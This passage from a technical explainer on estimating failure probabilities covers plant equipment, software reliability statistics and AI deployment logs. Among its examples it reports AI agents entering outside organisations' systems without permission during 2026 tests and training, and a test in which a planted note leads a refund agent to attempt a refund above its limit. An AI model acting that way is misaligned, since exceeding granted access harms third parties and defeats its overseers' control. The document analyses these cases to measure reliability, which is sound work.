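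### Separating the two parts

Testing similar equipment at different intervals can separate p0 from λ. The share of failed tests, plotted against the interval, follows a straight line that starts at p0 and has a slope of λ. Here the share rises from 0.001336 at 168 hours to 0.01852 at 8,760 hours. Dividing the difference by the extra 8,592 hours gives λ as 0.000002 per hour, and extending the line to an interval of zero gives p0 as 0.001. Real data scatter around the line. Plants also tend to test troublesome equipment more often, so the valves tested weekly may be worse than those tested yearly. That would raise the left end of the line, making p0 look too large and λ too small. Changing the interval on the same valves avoids this problem if nothing else changes.

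The other source of evidence is the repair record, which can suggest whether a part failed from waiting, as with a corroded stem, or from use, as with a part that snapped during the stroke. NRC's *Analysis of standby and demand stress failures modes* developed a way of sorting failures by cause and applied it to maintenance records for motor-operated valves and emergency diesel generators at two nuclear plants. Failures from standby stresses were modeled using the test interval, and failures from stresses such as vibration were modeled with a fixed probability per demand. According to the report, misusing the two models could make a plant's risk assessment misleading. Sorting by cause works even when every test followed the same idle time. However, it relies on mechanics having written down what they found, and some causes belong to both groups, such as when a bearing dries out over months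 and then seizes at start-up.

The balance between failures caused by standby stresses and those caused by demands varies a good deal by type of equipment. *Time-independent and time-dependent contributions to the unavailability of standby safety system components* used data from a US reporting system for nuclear plants. It attributed about 78% of failures in motor-operated valves, and about the same share in turbine-driven pumps, to standby stresses. For motor-driven pumps, it attributed about 63% to the stress of demands. A turbine-driven pump and a motor-driven pump that do the same job can therefore respond quite differently to a new test schedule.

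These percentages depend on how long the equipment stood idle. If the 78% came from valves with quarterly tests, the same valves would show about 54% with monthly tests and 93% with yearly ones. On the same assumption, switching from quarterly to monthly tests would lower p by about 43% for the valves but only 15% for the motor-driven pumps, before counting any extra wear from the tests.

Plants often have no such breakdown and use published averages. *Use of a Monte Carlo algorithm to establish an improved method*, a Virginia Tech thesis, criticized generic data for giving an estimate for only the dominant of a component's two ways of failing. A plant that used such data to set its test intervals could choose the wrong ones because, as the table shows, a standby rate with no p0 makes frequent testing look far more effective than it is.

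*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which gives current US averages, lists probabilities for failures on demand separately from rates for failures over time. It also shows how many demands a year each type of component receives. An average probability per demand still reflects the idle times usual in the industry, so analysts should adjust it for a plant with a very different schedule. Most of the data cover 2006 to 2020, compared with 1998 to 2002 in the original study. Even fifteen years across all US commercial plants was too short for many of the events that can start an accident, so the estimates for these had to use longer periods.

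### Failures found after the window closes

A log contains only the failures that someone has found. Suppose a billing program miscalculates an invoice about once every five days, at random, and customers complain about each mistake an average of 60 days later. At the end of the first month there have been about six wrong invoices, but the company probably knows of only one.

The expected share is easy to derive if each undiscovered failure has the same chance of coming to light on any day, which makes the delays exponential with a mean D. A failure with a time u left before the window closes is known by the end with probability 1 − e^(−u/D). Failures occur evenly through the window, so u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, and the average is

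share known = (1/T) ∫₀^T (1 − e^(−u/D)) du = 1 − (D/T)(1 − e^(−T/D)).

For a 30-day window and a 60-day mean delay, D/T is 2 and e^(−T/D) is 0.607, so the share is 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.607), or 21%. For a 360-day window with the same mean delay, the share is 83%.

| Window, with a mean delay of 60 days | Failures that occurred | Failures known at the end | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 1.3 | 21% |
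| 90 days | 18 | 8.7 | 48% |
| 180 days | 36 | 24.6 | 68% |
| 360 days | 72 | 60.0 | 83% |
| 720 days | 144 | 132.0 | 92% |

As the window lengthens, the number of missing failures levels off at about 12, the number expected in 60 days. That is a small share of the failures in a long window, but missing failures can make up most of the total in a short one. When the window T is much shorter than the delay D, the share of failures known is roughly T/(2D). Halving the window then halves both the number of failures and the share known, so the known count falls to a quarter.

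Dividing the known count by the share of failures already discovered corrects the average, but it requires a reliable value of D, the mean delay before discovery. The short record cannot provide one because it contains only delays shorter than the window. In the 30-day log, the discovered failures took about nine days on average to come to light, although the true mean is 60 days. An analyst who used nine days in the formula would conclude that about 70% of the failures were already known, when the figure is 21%. D has to be estimated from an older record in which nearly every failure has had time to be discovered.

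Waiting is often the better correction. If the company leaves the window at 30 days but counts its failures 60 days after the window closes, it will know of 71% of them. After 180 days it will know of 96%. These figures assume that every mistake is eventually discovered. If customers never notice half of them, the percentages are halved, however long the company waits. A chatbot's invented references can be undercounted in the same way, because a user may check them months later or not at all.

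In standby equipment, however, a scheduled test reveals hidden faults all at once. If the manager's valve has its annual test on 31 December, a log that closes on 30 December will miss any seizure that year unless a real signal happened to expose it. Extending the log by one day would capture it. A six-month log kept between annual tests may therefore show no seizures across a whole fleet, however many valves have seized.

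A test that exposes a fault often doesn't show when it began. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own analysts, gives two rules for how long to treat a component as out of action. If the evidence shows that the fault was present throughout the period t since the component last worked, the duration is t plus the repair time. If the fault could have begun at any point in that period, the duration is t/2 plus the repair time. Suppose the manager's valve last closed correctly on 1 October and the December test found it seized 91 days later. The second rule gives about 45 days plus the repair time, but the valve had in fact seized on 25 November, 36 days before the test. The rule is right on average when failures are equally likely throughout the period, but it can be quite inaccurate for a single failure. That error matters more in a record of one failure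 than in a record of fifty. Dating the failure by the test would be worse, because it would count the valve as working during the weeks it was stuck.

Late discovery and a low expected number of demands can both lower the same estimate. In the one-month trial at two demands a year, φT was one-sixth of p. If staff discovered failed shutdowns with the same 60-day mean delay and the analyst estimated φ from the failures discovered by the end of the month, the estimate of φT would average 0.00036, about 1/28 of the true p of 0.01.

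### What to look for in a record

Multiplying a failure rate by the length of the observation period gives the expected number of failures in that period, not the probability of failure on demand. Halving the period halves the expected number, but the fraction of demands that fail should stay about the same, apart from chance variation. If a report presents the expected number as a probability and omits the number of demands, readers cannot tell how far wrong it is.

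The analyst can check whether idle time matters by grouping tests and demands by how long the equipment had been idle. With the values used above, the share of failures rises about 14-fold from weekly to yearly intervals. A fixed probability per demand would give no rise, and a pure standby rate would give a 52-fold rise. If every test followed the same idle time, the analyst cannot use the test record to distinguish these cases and has only the repair notes as evidence.

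Late discovery makes failures seem rarer towards the end of the window. In the 30-day billing log, the company knows of about 34% of the mistakes from the first ten days but only 8% of those from the last ten. A manager who plotted the known mistakes by date would see the error rate fall by three quarters and might credit a recent software update, although the true rate hadn't changed. Keeping dated copies of the log exposes the problem. If a copy made at the end of March lists one mistake for March and a copy made at the end of May lists four, the first count was incomplete, and the second may be too.

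## Counting demands and failures in an AI deployment record

An AI deployment record is a log of an AI system's use over a period, along with the failures that someone found in it. A plant can count its shutdown signals, but a log of AI use contains messages, conversations, tasks and hours, and an analyst could treat any of them as demands. Suppose a company's assistant handled 10 million turns (a user's message and the reply to it) in June, across 200,000 conversations of 50 turns each. If 1,000 replies contained an invented reference, the assistant failed on 0.01% of turns. If no conversation had more than one bad reply, it also failed in 0.5% of conversations. A reader who sees either figure without its unit could be wrong by a factor of 50.

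### Choosing the unit

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. It requires the evaluator to fix one unit of exposure, such as a request, session or transaction, and to name the denominator of every rate. Nobody has yet tested whether the whole procedure improves decisions, but this part takes almost no effort.

The unit counted as a demand should usually match the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to trust the next reply needs the failure probability per turn, while a manager deciding whether to give an agent another overnight job needs the failure probability per task.

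| Unit | Suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Failures visible in a single reply, such as an invented reference | Each turn depends on the turns before it |
| Conversation | Failures that build up over several messages, or that harm a user once however many replies are bad | A chat of two messages counts the same as one of 200 |
| Agent task | Deciding whether to hand over another task of the same kind | Tasks differ in length and difficulty |
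| Hour of operation | Long agent runs of uneven length | The amount of work done in an hour varies |
| Mile | Vehicles, whose opportunities to crash grow with distance | An empty motorway mile counts the same as a mile of city traffic |

Failure rates per hour need the most care. If an upgrade lets an agent work twice as fast, it takes twice as many actions per hour, and its hourly failure rate doubles even though each action is as reliable as before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly to the usual calculations of mean time between failures, because fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how an AI system makes decisions, and because the system can fail in ways its designers never anticipated. The objection is fair, but it applies to other units too, since a new release can change p per turn just as easily. Whatever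 the unit, the analyst should start a fresh count when the model, its instructions or its tools change substantially.

### Converting between units

If each of k turns fails independently with the same probability p, the probability of at least one failure in the conversation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability of failure per turn, p, is 0.0001, the probability of at least one failure in a 50-turn conversation, P, is 0.00499, or about 0.5%. Over 500 turns, P is 4.9%. The formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) converts the probability per conversation back to the probability per turn, where k is the number of turns. The same conversion works for trips and miles, with k as the number of miles in a trip.

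The conversion between p and P assumes that failures are independent, so it does not hold when they cluster within conversations. If every turn has the same p, P lies between p and kp however the failures depend on one another. For the assistant, that range is 0.01% to 0.5%, and assuming independence gives a value almost at the top. P is at the bottom of the range when all 1,000 bad replies fall in 20 conversations in which every reply was bad. An analyst who knew only that 20 of 200,000 conversations had failed, and converted that back to a per-turn probability, would get 0.000002, which is 50 times too low.

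Uneven conversation length matters little when p, the failure probability per turn, is small. Suppose half of the conversations have one turn and half have 99, so the average is 50. With p at 0.0001, using the average length makes almost no difference. With p at 0.01, it gives 39% as the share of conversations with at least one failure, when the correct figure is 32%, because repeat failures in a long conversation count only once.

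The risk may also change during a conversation. Suppose the assistant never fails in its first 40 turns and fails on one in 2,000 turns after that. Its average failure rate over 50 turns is 0.0001 per turn, and the formula gives the right answer for a 50-turn conversation. For a ten-turn conversation it gives 0.1%, although the true probability is zero.

Some failures have no per-turn rate. An assistant might talk a user into a bad investment over 30 messages, none of which looks wrong by itself, so the analyst has to read and judge whole conversations. If the log allows it, dividing failed conversations by all conversations is generally better than converting a per-turn rate, because it requires no assumption about how failures are distributed within conversations.

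### Occasions on which the failure could have happened

Suppose that the assistant had internet access in only 4,000 of the 200,000 conversations in June, and that in two of those 4,000 it entered an outside system without permission. The estimated probability of failure on demand is two in 4,000, or 0.05%. Dividing by all 200,000 conversations would give 0.001%, one-fiftieth of that estimate, because it counts 196,000 conversations that could not have produced this failure and so provide no evidence that the assistant avoids it.

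The difference shows up as soon as usage changes. If the company extends internet access to 100,000 conversations a month, the 0.05% predicts 50 such failures a month. The 0.001% predicts two. (Two failures are too few to support a precise estimate, but that uncertainty affects both predictions equally.)

An analyst can narrow the denominator too far. Counting only conversations in which the assistant tried to enter an outside system measures how often it succeeds once it tries. That rate is useful for judging the system's security, but not for deciding whether to grant the assistant access. A good rule is to define demands by conditions that someone could check before the outcome, such as whether internet access was switched on.

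A failure rate from tests that provoke failures on purpose must be adjusted for how often the provoking condition occurs in use. Srivastava works through an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a planted note led the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. This 15% rate applies only to requests that carry such a note. If one real request in 10,000 carried one, and the tests were representative of those notes, about 0.0015% of all requests would lead to an excessive attempt. Srivastava then adds a check on the server, outside the model. Planted notes still lead to attempts, but none of 60 forced attempts completes. The analyst must therefore decide whether a failure means an attempt by the model or money leaving the company. Either definition is defensible, as long as the count and the denominator refer to the same thing.

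Even if demands are counted correctly, the failure rate can mislead when the mix of demands is unrepresentative. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a program that recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and finds an error rate of 6%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and finds 14%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the error rate on a random picture would be 9.3%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the separate error rates for cats and dogs by their real proportions. An analyst can do the same with types of request in a chatbot log, provided the log shows the type and contains enough cases of each.

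### Mismatched exposure in compliance data

Regulators often require companies to report failures but not the figures needed to estimate a failure probability. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people repeatedly misread such reports as though they were designed for comparing systems. Their main case is driverless cars. Companies testing them in California have reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stopped and a person or a fallback took over. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low number of disengagements per mile could reflect a good system or easy roads. The historical reports also left out private roads, simulation and driving in other states.

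The crash reports collected by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, include no measure of exposure. A company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report even if its cars are safer. Lin and colleagues conclude that analysts must account for exposure when they frame the question, rather than correct for it afterwards. Several reports may also describe the same crash.

Lin and colleagues estimate no rates in their position paper, which mainly discusses comparisons between systems. But estimating p requires a denominator even for a single system, and they warn that exposure data may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start. Usually only the operator has these data, and the operator has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues therefore want operators to publish their definitions and methods and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis.

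Recent reports about AI agents contain incident and run counts that would make a poor failure rate if combined. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* relays a September 2026 report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Dividing the incidents by the runs gives roughly one incident in 100,000 runs, but this figure has almost no meaning, partly because the incidents come from two companies and the runs from only one. The incidents also include failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, the run total does not show how many of those runs could have reached an outside system.

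### Correcting for detector errors

Nobody reads 10 million turns, so a company relies on a detector, which may be a set of rules or another AI model. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound items that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure probability is p, the share of items flagged is

a = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

The first term is real failures and the second is false alarms. Solving for p gives

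p = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of screening tests. It requires a detector that does better than chance, meaning Se + Sp is more than 1.

Even a detector with 99.99% specificity wrongly flags ten of every 100,000 sound turns. Suppose the assistant reveals one customer's data to another in one turn in 100,000, and the detector catches 90% of these failures. June's 10 million turns then contain 100 real failures, and the detector flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 sound turns. Only 8% of the 1,090 flags are real, so counting them all as failures would overestimate p by a factor of about 11.

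The formula recovers the correct value of one in 100,000, but only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly. If the analyst uses 99.99%, the estimate is 12 times too high when the true specificity is 99.98%, and negative when it is 99.995%. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a great deal of work. A check on a million turns known to be sound would produce about 100 false flags, give or take ten by chance. Ten per million is one in 100,000, which is as large as the failure probability being estimated.

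For rare failures it is therefore better to have people examine every flag than to subtract an estimated number of false ones. If reviewers dismiss all 1,000 false flags and confirm the 90 real failures, dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. But if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, the estimated total rises to 111.

Reading a random sample of unflagged turns rarely helps to find the failures the detector missed, because there are only ten among nearly 10 million turns, and reading 10,000 of those turns would give about a 1% chance of finding even one. A more practical method is to plant known failures and count how many the detector catches. Srivastava recommends planted errors for measuring how well human supervisors catch mistakes, and the same idea works for software. However, planted failures are probably easier to spot than real ones, which makes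 the sensitivity look too high and the corrected p too low. If nobody has measured sensitivity, the confirmed count is only a minimum for the true number of failures.

Sensitivity also depends on how people interpret an alert. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report on an OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026, the company found similar cases, not all of which its monitoring had flagged at the expected severity. In some situations, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted had been taken to mean that it had not reached an outside service, although its requests had gone out. Recording those cases as blocked attempts would undercount successful ones.

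### Failures discovered months later

Even a perfect detector gives the wrong count if someone runs it too late. In three cases that became public in 2026, AI models had entered real organisations' systems months earlier, during training or tests.

In the first, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that this happened in June. According to government documents described by Information Age, it happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the access. (Tom's Hardware counts 84, apparently because it was still 18 June in the United States.) The public learned of it on 24 September, Australian time,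 when Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

In the second case, Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reported Anthropic's 30 July disclosure about tests dating back to April. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* also dates the disclosure to July. Anthropic therefore made the disclosure three to four months after the earliest tests, though it may have known about the breaches for part of that time.

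In the third case, a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that the testing firm alerted Google at the end of July and that Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) gives the same months and adds that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary.

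| Case | Happened | Company knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July at the latest | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | 18 September |

A public record closed on 30 June would have included none of these cases, although all three had already begun. OpenAI's and Google's own records would not have included their cases either. The public count would have been one by 31 July and would have reached three only by the end of September.

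These cases can't supply the mean delay needed to correct a short record. They attracted attention partly because they took so long to emerge, so they are hardly a fair sample. Delays also vary widely within one company. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes in the incident of 20 September, according to Tom's Hardware. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing old activity after a separate incident in July. Like the annual inspection of the plant's valve, such a review can reveal months of hidden failures at once, whereas the correction for late discovery assumed that failures come to light steadily.

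The same review identified activity at three other Australian sites. At one, the model received configuration details and logs. At another, it is unclear whether the model should have been able to reach what it retrieved. At the third, the downloaded material appears to have been public, but separate attempts to get past access controls failed. An analyst could reasonably count anything from one to four failures across all four sites, depending on whether attempts and doubtful cases count. The total for June was still provisional in late September, when OpenAI expected its review of past activity to take several more months.

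## Estimating from few or no failures

An analyst who has counted the right demands and the failures among them can estimate p by dividing failures by demands. This works well with 50 failures but badly with one or none. Suppose p is 0.001 and the log holds 100 demands, so the expected number of failures is 0.1. About 90.5% of such logs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Another 9% contain one failure and give 0.01, ten times the true value. The remaining 0.5% give at least 20 times the true value.

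The estimates average exactly 0.001 over many logs, but that is little help to someone who has only one. A log of 100 demands cannot give an estimate between 0 and 0.01, so it cannot estimate 0.001 well. A buyer who compared ten equally good systems on logs of this length would typically see nine with no failures and one with an estimated failure probability ten times its true value.

### The rule of three

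When a log shows no failures, an analyst can still work out how large p could be before such a log became surprising. The probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. It reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound, the largest failure probability compatible with the record at that confidence level. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

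| Failure-free demands, n | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The plant manager's four successful closures are therefore compatible with a valve that fails on half of its demands. Lowering the bound tenfold would require roughly ten times as many demands, still without a failure, and even more if failures tend to cluster.

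The 95% means that, whatever the true p, at least 95% of records of a given length will produce a bound at or above it. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this valve's p is below the bound, since that claim would require a prior belief about p.

The same reasoning applies to failures over time. The probability of no failures in an exposure T is e^(−λT), which equals 5% when λ is about 3/T. If 100 valves are each in service for a year and the annual inspection finds none of them seized, the exposure is 100 valve-years and λ is at most 0.03 per year at 95% confidence. With annual tests, λτ/2 gives a PFDavg of at most 1.5% from seizures, not counting jams.

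### Bounds after one or more failures

With r failures in n demands, the exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which r or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to r.

For one failure and a small p, this becomes e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05, where μ = np. The solution is μ = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. For larger r, statistical software gives the bound directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. For failures over time, the bound is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom, divided by T.

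| Failures, r | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | 95% bound compared with r/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4.6/n | |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.6/n | 4.7 times higher |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.4/n | 3.1 times higher |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 10.0/n | 2.6 times higher |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 13.1/n | 2.1 times higher |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 20.1/n | 1.7 times higher |

A lower bound is the value of p at which r or more failures would occur with a probability of 5%. For one failure it is about 0.05/n, so the upper bound is 92 times the lower. For ten failures, the upper bound is only three times the lower.

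For the assistant that entered outside systems in two of 4,000 conversations, the bounds on p are 0.009% and 0.157%. Over 100,000 conversations, these bounds give a range of 9 to 157 such failures, compared with the earlier forecast of 50.

Testers have to fix the number of permitted failures in advance. Demonstrating a p below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands with no failures, or 4,700 with at most one. Suppose a team plans for 3,000 and extends the test to 4,700 only if it sees one failure. A system with a p of exactly 0.001 then has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

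### The requirements in Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508, Part 7, includes guidance on judging existing software by its operating history. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the requirement as 3 × 10^x failure-free demands for 95% confidence that p is below 10^−x, and 4.6 × 10^x for 99% confidence. The 3 is the rule of three, and the 4.6 is −ln 0.01. For software that runs continuously, the same numbers of failure-free hours give the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10^−x per hour. Ladkin relates these figures to the four safety integrity levels (SILs).

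| Level | p below | Demands for 95% | Demands for 99% | Failures per hour below | Hours for 95% | Hours for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−1 | 30 | 46 | 10^−5 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−2 | 300 | 460 | 10^−6 | 3 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10^−7 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10^−8 | 3 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 |

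Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the annex's own table, which requires ten times as much: 300 demands for SIL 1 at 95% confidence and 300,000 for SIL 4. Each level covers a range of p, and SIL 4 runs from 10^−5 to 10^−4. Ladkin's figures are enough to show that p lies below the top of the range, while the annex's figures are enough to show that it lies below the bottom. Anyone who quotes a requirement by its SIL should therefore add the value of p. (The reproduced table also requires fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95% at SIL 1, which must be a misprint for 4.6 × 10^6.)

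Accumulating 3 × 10^8 hours would take about 34,000 years with one installation and about three and a half years with 10,000. Daniels and Tudor object to adding hours across installations, because a million copies that each run for an hour give no evidence about the second hour. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. The day before it failed, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.0001 per hour.

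Ladkin accepts the statistics but insists that the urn model's conditions on starting state and failure detection must hold strictly, and that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. The formulas are sound, but a count of failure-free hours does not justify using them unless these conditions are also met. He describes a program whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without jamming would have revealed this dependence. Annex D calls its method particularly appropriate for operating systems, but Ladkin thinks the conditions are close to impossible to meet for such software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe the annex's information as sparse and sometimes misleading.

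### Records that stop at the first failure

Many records end because something failed. For example, a company suspends its assistant after the first serious failure, and an analyst divides one failure by the number of demands up to that point. This estimate is too high on average because the record stops just after a failure, when the observed failure rate is at a peak.

If the first failure comes on demand N and p is estimated as 1/N, the average estimate is −p ln p/(1 − p). When the true p is 0.01, this average is 0.047, or 4.7 times the true value. When p is 0.001, it is 6.9 times the true value. Records that end very early cause most of the excess, since a failure on the first demand gives an estimate of 1. The typical error is smaller, with half of all records giving an estimate at least 1.4 times the true p.

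Counting over a period chosen in advance removes the bias. If the record has to stop at the r-th failure, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p when r is at least 2. With one failure, this formula gives zero for any N above 1, so a record that ended at its first failure cannot provide a sensible point estimate of p.

A record that ends at its first failure can still provide an upper bound on the failure probability. If that failure occurred on demand N, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(N − 1)), or about 3/N, because a first failure on demand N or later requires N − 1 successes. If N was chosen in advance and one failure occurred in those N demands, the bound is about 4.7/N. An analyst who doesn't know why the record ended should use 4.7/N, the more cautious bound.

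Starting the count just after the most recent failure causes the opposite error, because that window contains no failures however unreliable the system is.

### Uniform and Jeffreys priors

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the next demand will fail, which an upper bound does not. It requires a prior, a distribution that expresses how likely the analyst considers each value of p before seeing the record. The analyst multiplies the prior by the probability of the record at each value of p and rescales the result to get the posterior distribution.

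The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After r failures in n demands, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + r and b + n − r. Its mean, (a + r)/(a + b + n), is the probability that the next demand fails. The uniform prior sets a and b to 1 and treats all values of p as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 1/2, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether they work with p or another measure, such as the odds of failure.

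| After n demands and no failures | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that p is below 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Probability that the next demand fails | 1/(n + 2) | 1/(2n + 2) |
| Value that p is below with 95% probability | About 3.0/n | About 1.9/n |
| Probability that the next n demands all succeed | About 50% | About 71% |

The choice of prior matters most when the record contains the fewest failures. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the two priors give probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05% for failure on the next demand, a twofold difference. After ten failures in 1,000 demands, the two estimates differ by only 5%.

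Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that either prior can be dangerously optimistic after few or no failures, because each adds unjustified assumptions. The uniform prior can be too optimistic even though its average p is 0.5, because nearly all of its probability is on values of p so high that a few dozen successes rule them out.

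### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with almost no prior knowledge could conclude from a program that had run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate λ and gave every value of λ the same prior weight. The probability of no failures in t₀ is e^(−λt₀), so the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability that the program survives a further time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this posterior:

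∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is 1/2. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

The exact odds depend on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior for a rate, the chance of lasting as long again without failure is 71%, and it falls to 50% for a period three times as long as the record. Littlewood and Strigini concede that people can disagree about how to represent ignorance, but such differences are too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

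They also worked backwards from a desired conclusion to the prior it would require. Suppose a program must have even odds of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure. One prior that gives those odds after the test already gives a 45.8% chance before it, so the test adds only about four percentage points. Someone who believes after 1,000 hours that a program will probably last a million must have almost believed it beforehand.

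### Infeasible test times

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) by calculating how long tests would have to last. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten.

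Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test, but it often passes systems that are far too unreliable. If the tester sets the pass mark so that a system that meets the requirement has a 5% chance of rejection, a system that fails ten times as often passes about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures cuts this to about 1% but triples the expected length of the test, to 342 years with 10,000 copies.

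Removing bugs as they appear takes too long to reach very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after several rounds of fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 17 fixes to reach a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour at one input a minute. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at 1,000 times normal speed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it lowers the failure rate by less.

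Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a vote of their outputs. If the versions failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be the product of their small failure probabilities, which is tiny. But checking for independence takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

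These arguments do not set a fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the limits of 10^−4 or 10^−5 that other authors had attributed to them. They point out that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubts are now about whether the test set-up is right and whether it judges the outputs correctly. A chatbot with a million requests a day receives 300,000, the annex's figure for SIL 4, in about seven hours, but judging that many answers correctly takes much longer.

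### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors know something about a system before they test it, but not enough to justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this method to software that may have no faults.

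Suppose the program in the plant's shutdown controller has handled 1,000 realistic simulated signals without a failure, and the manager wants to know the probability that it will handle the next 1,000. From the proofs, inspections and the developer's earlier work, the assessor can defend a prior probability of 50% that the program contains no fault that could prevent a shutdown. This prior belief is partial because the assessor makes no claim about how often the program would fail if it did contain such a fault.

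The calculation then needs the worst prior compatible with that belief. Half of the probability sits at p = 0, and the other half could be spread in any way between 0 and 1. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst arrangement puts this second half at a single value, x. If c is the probability that the program is fault-free, the probability of m further successes after n successes is

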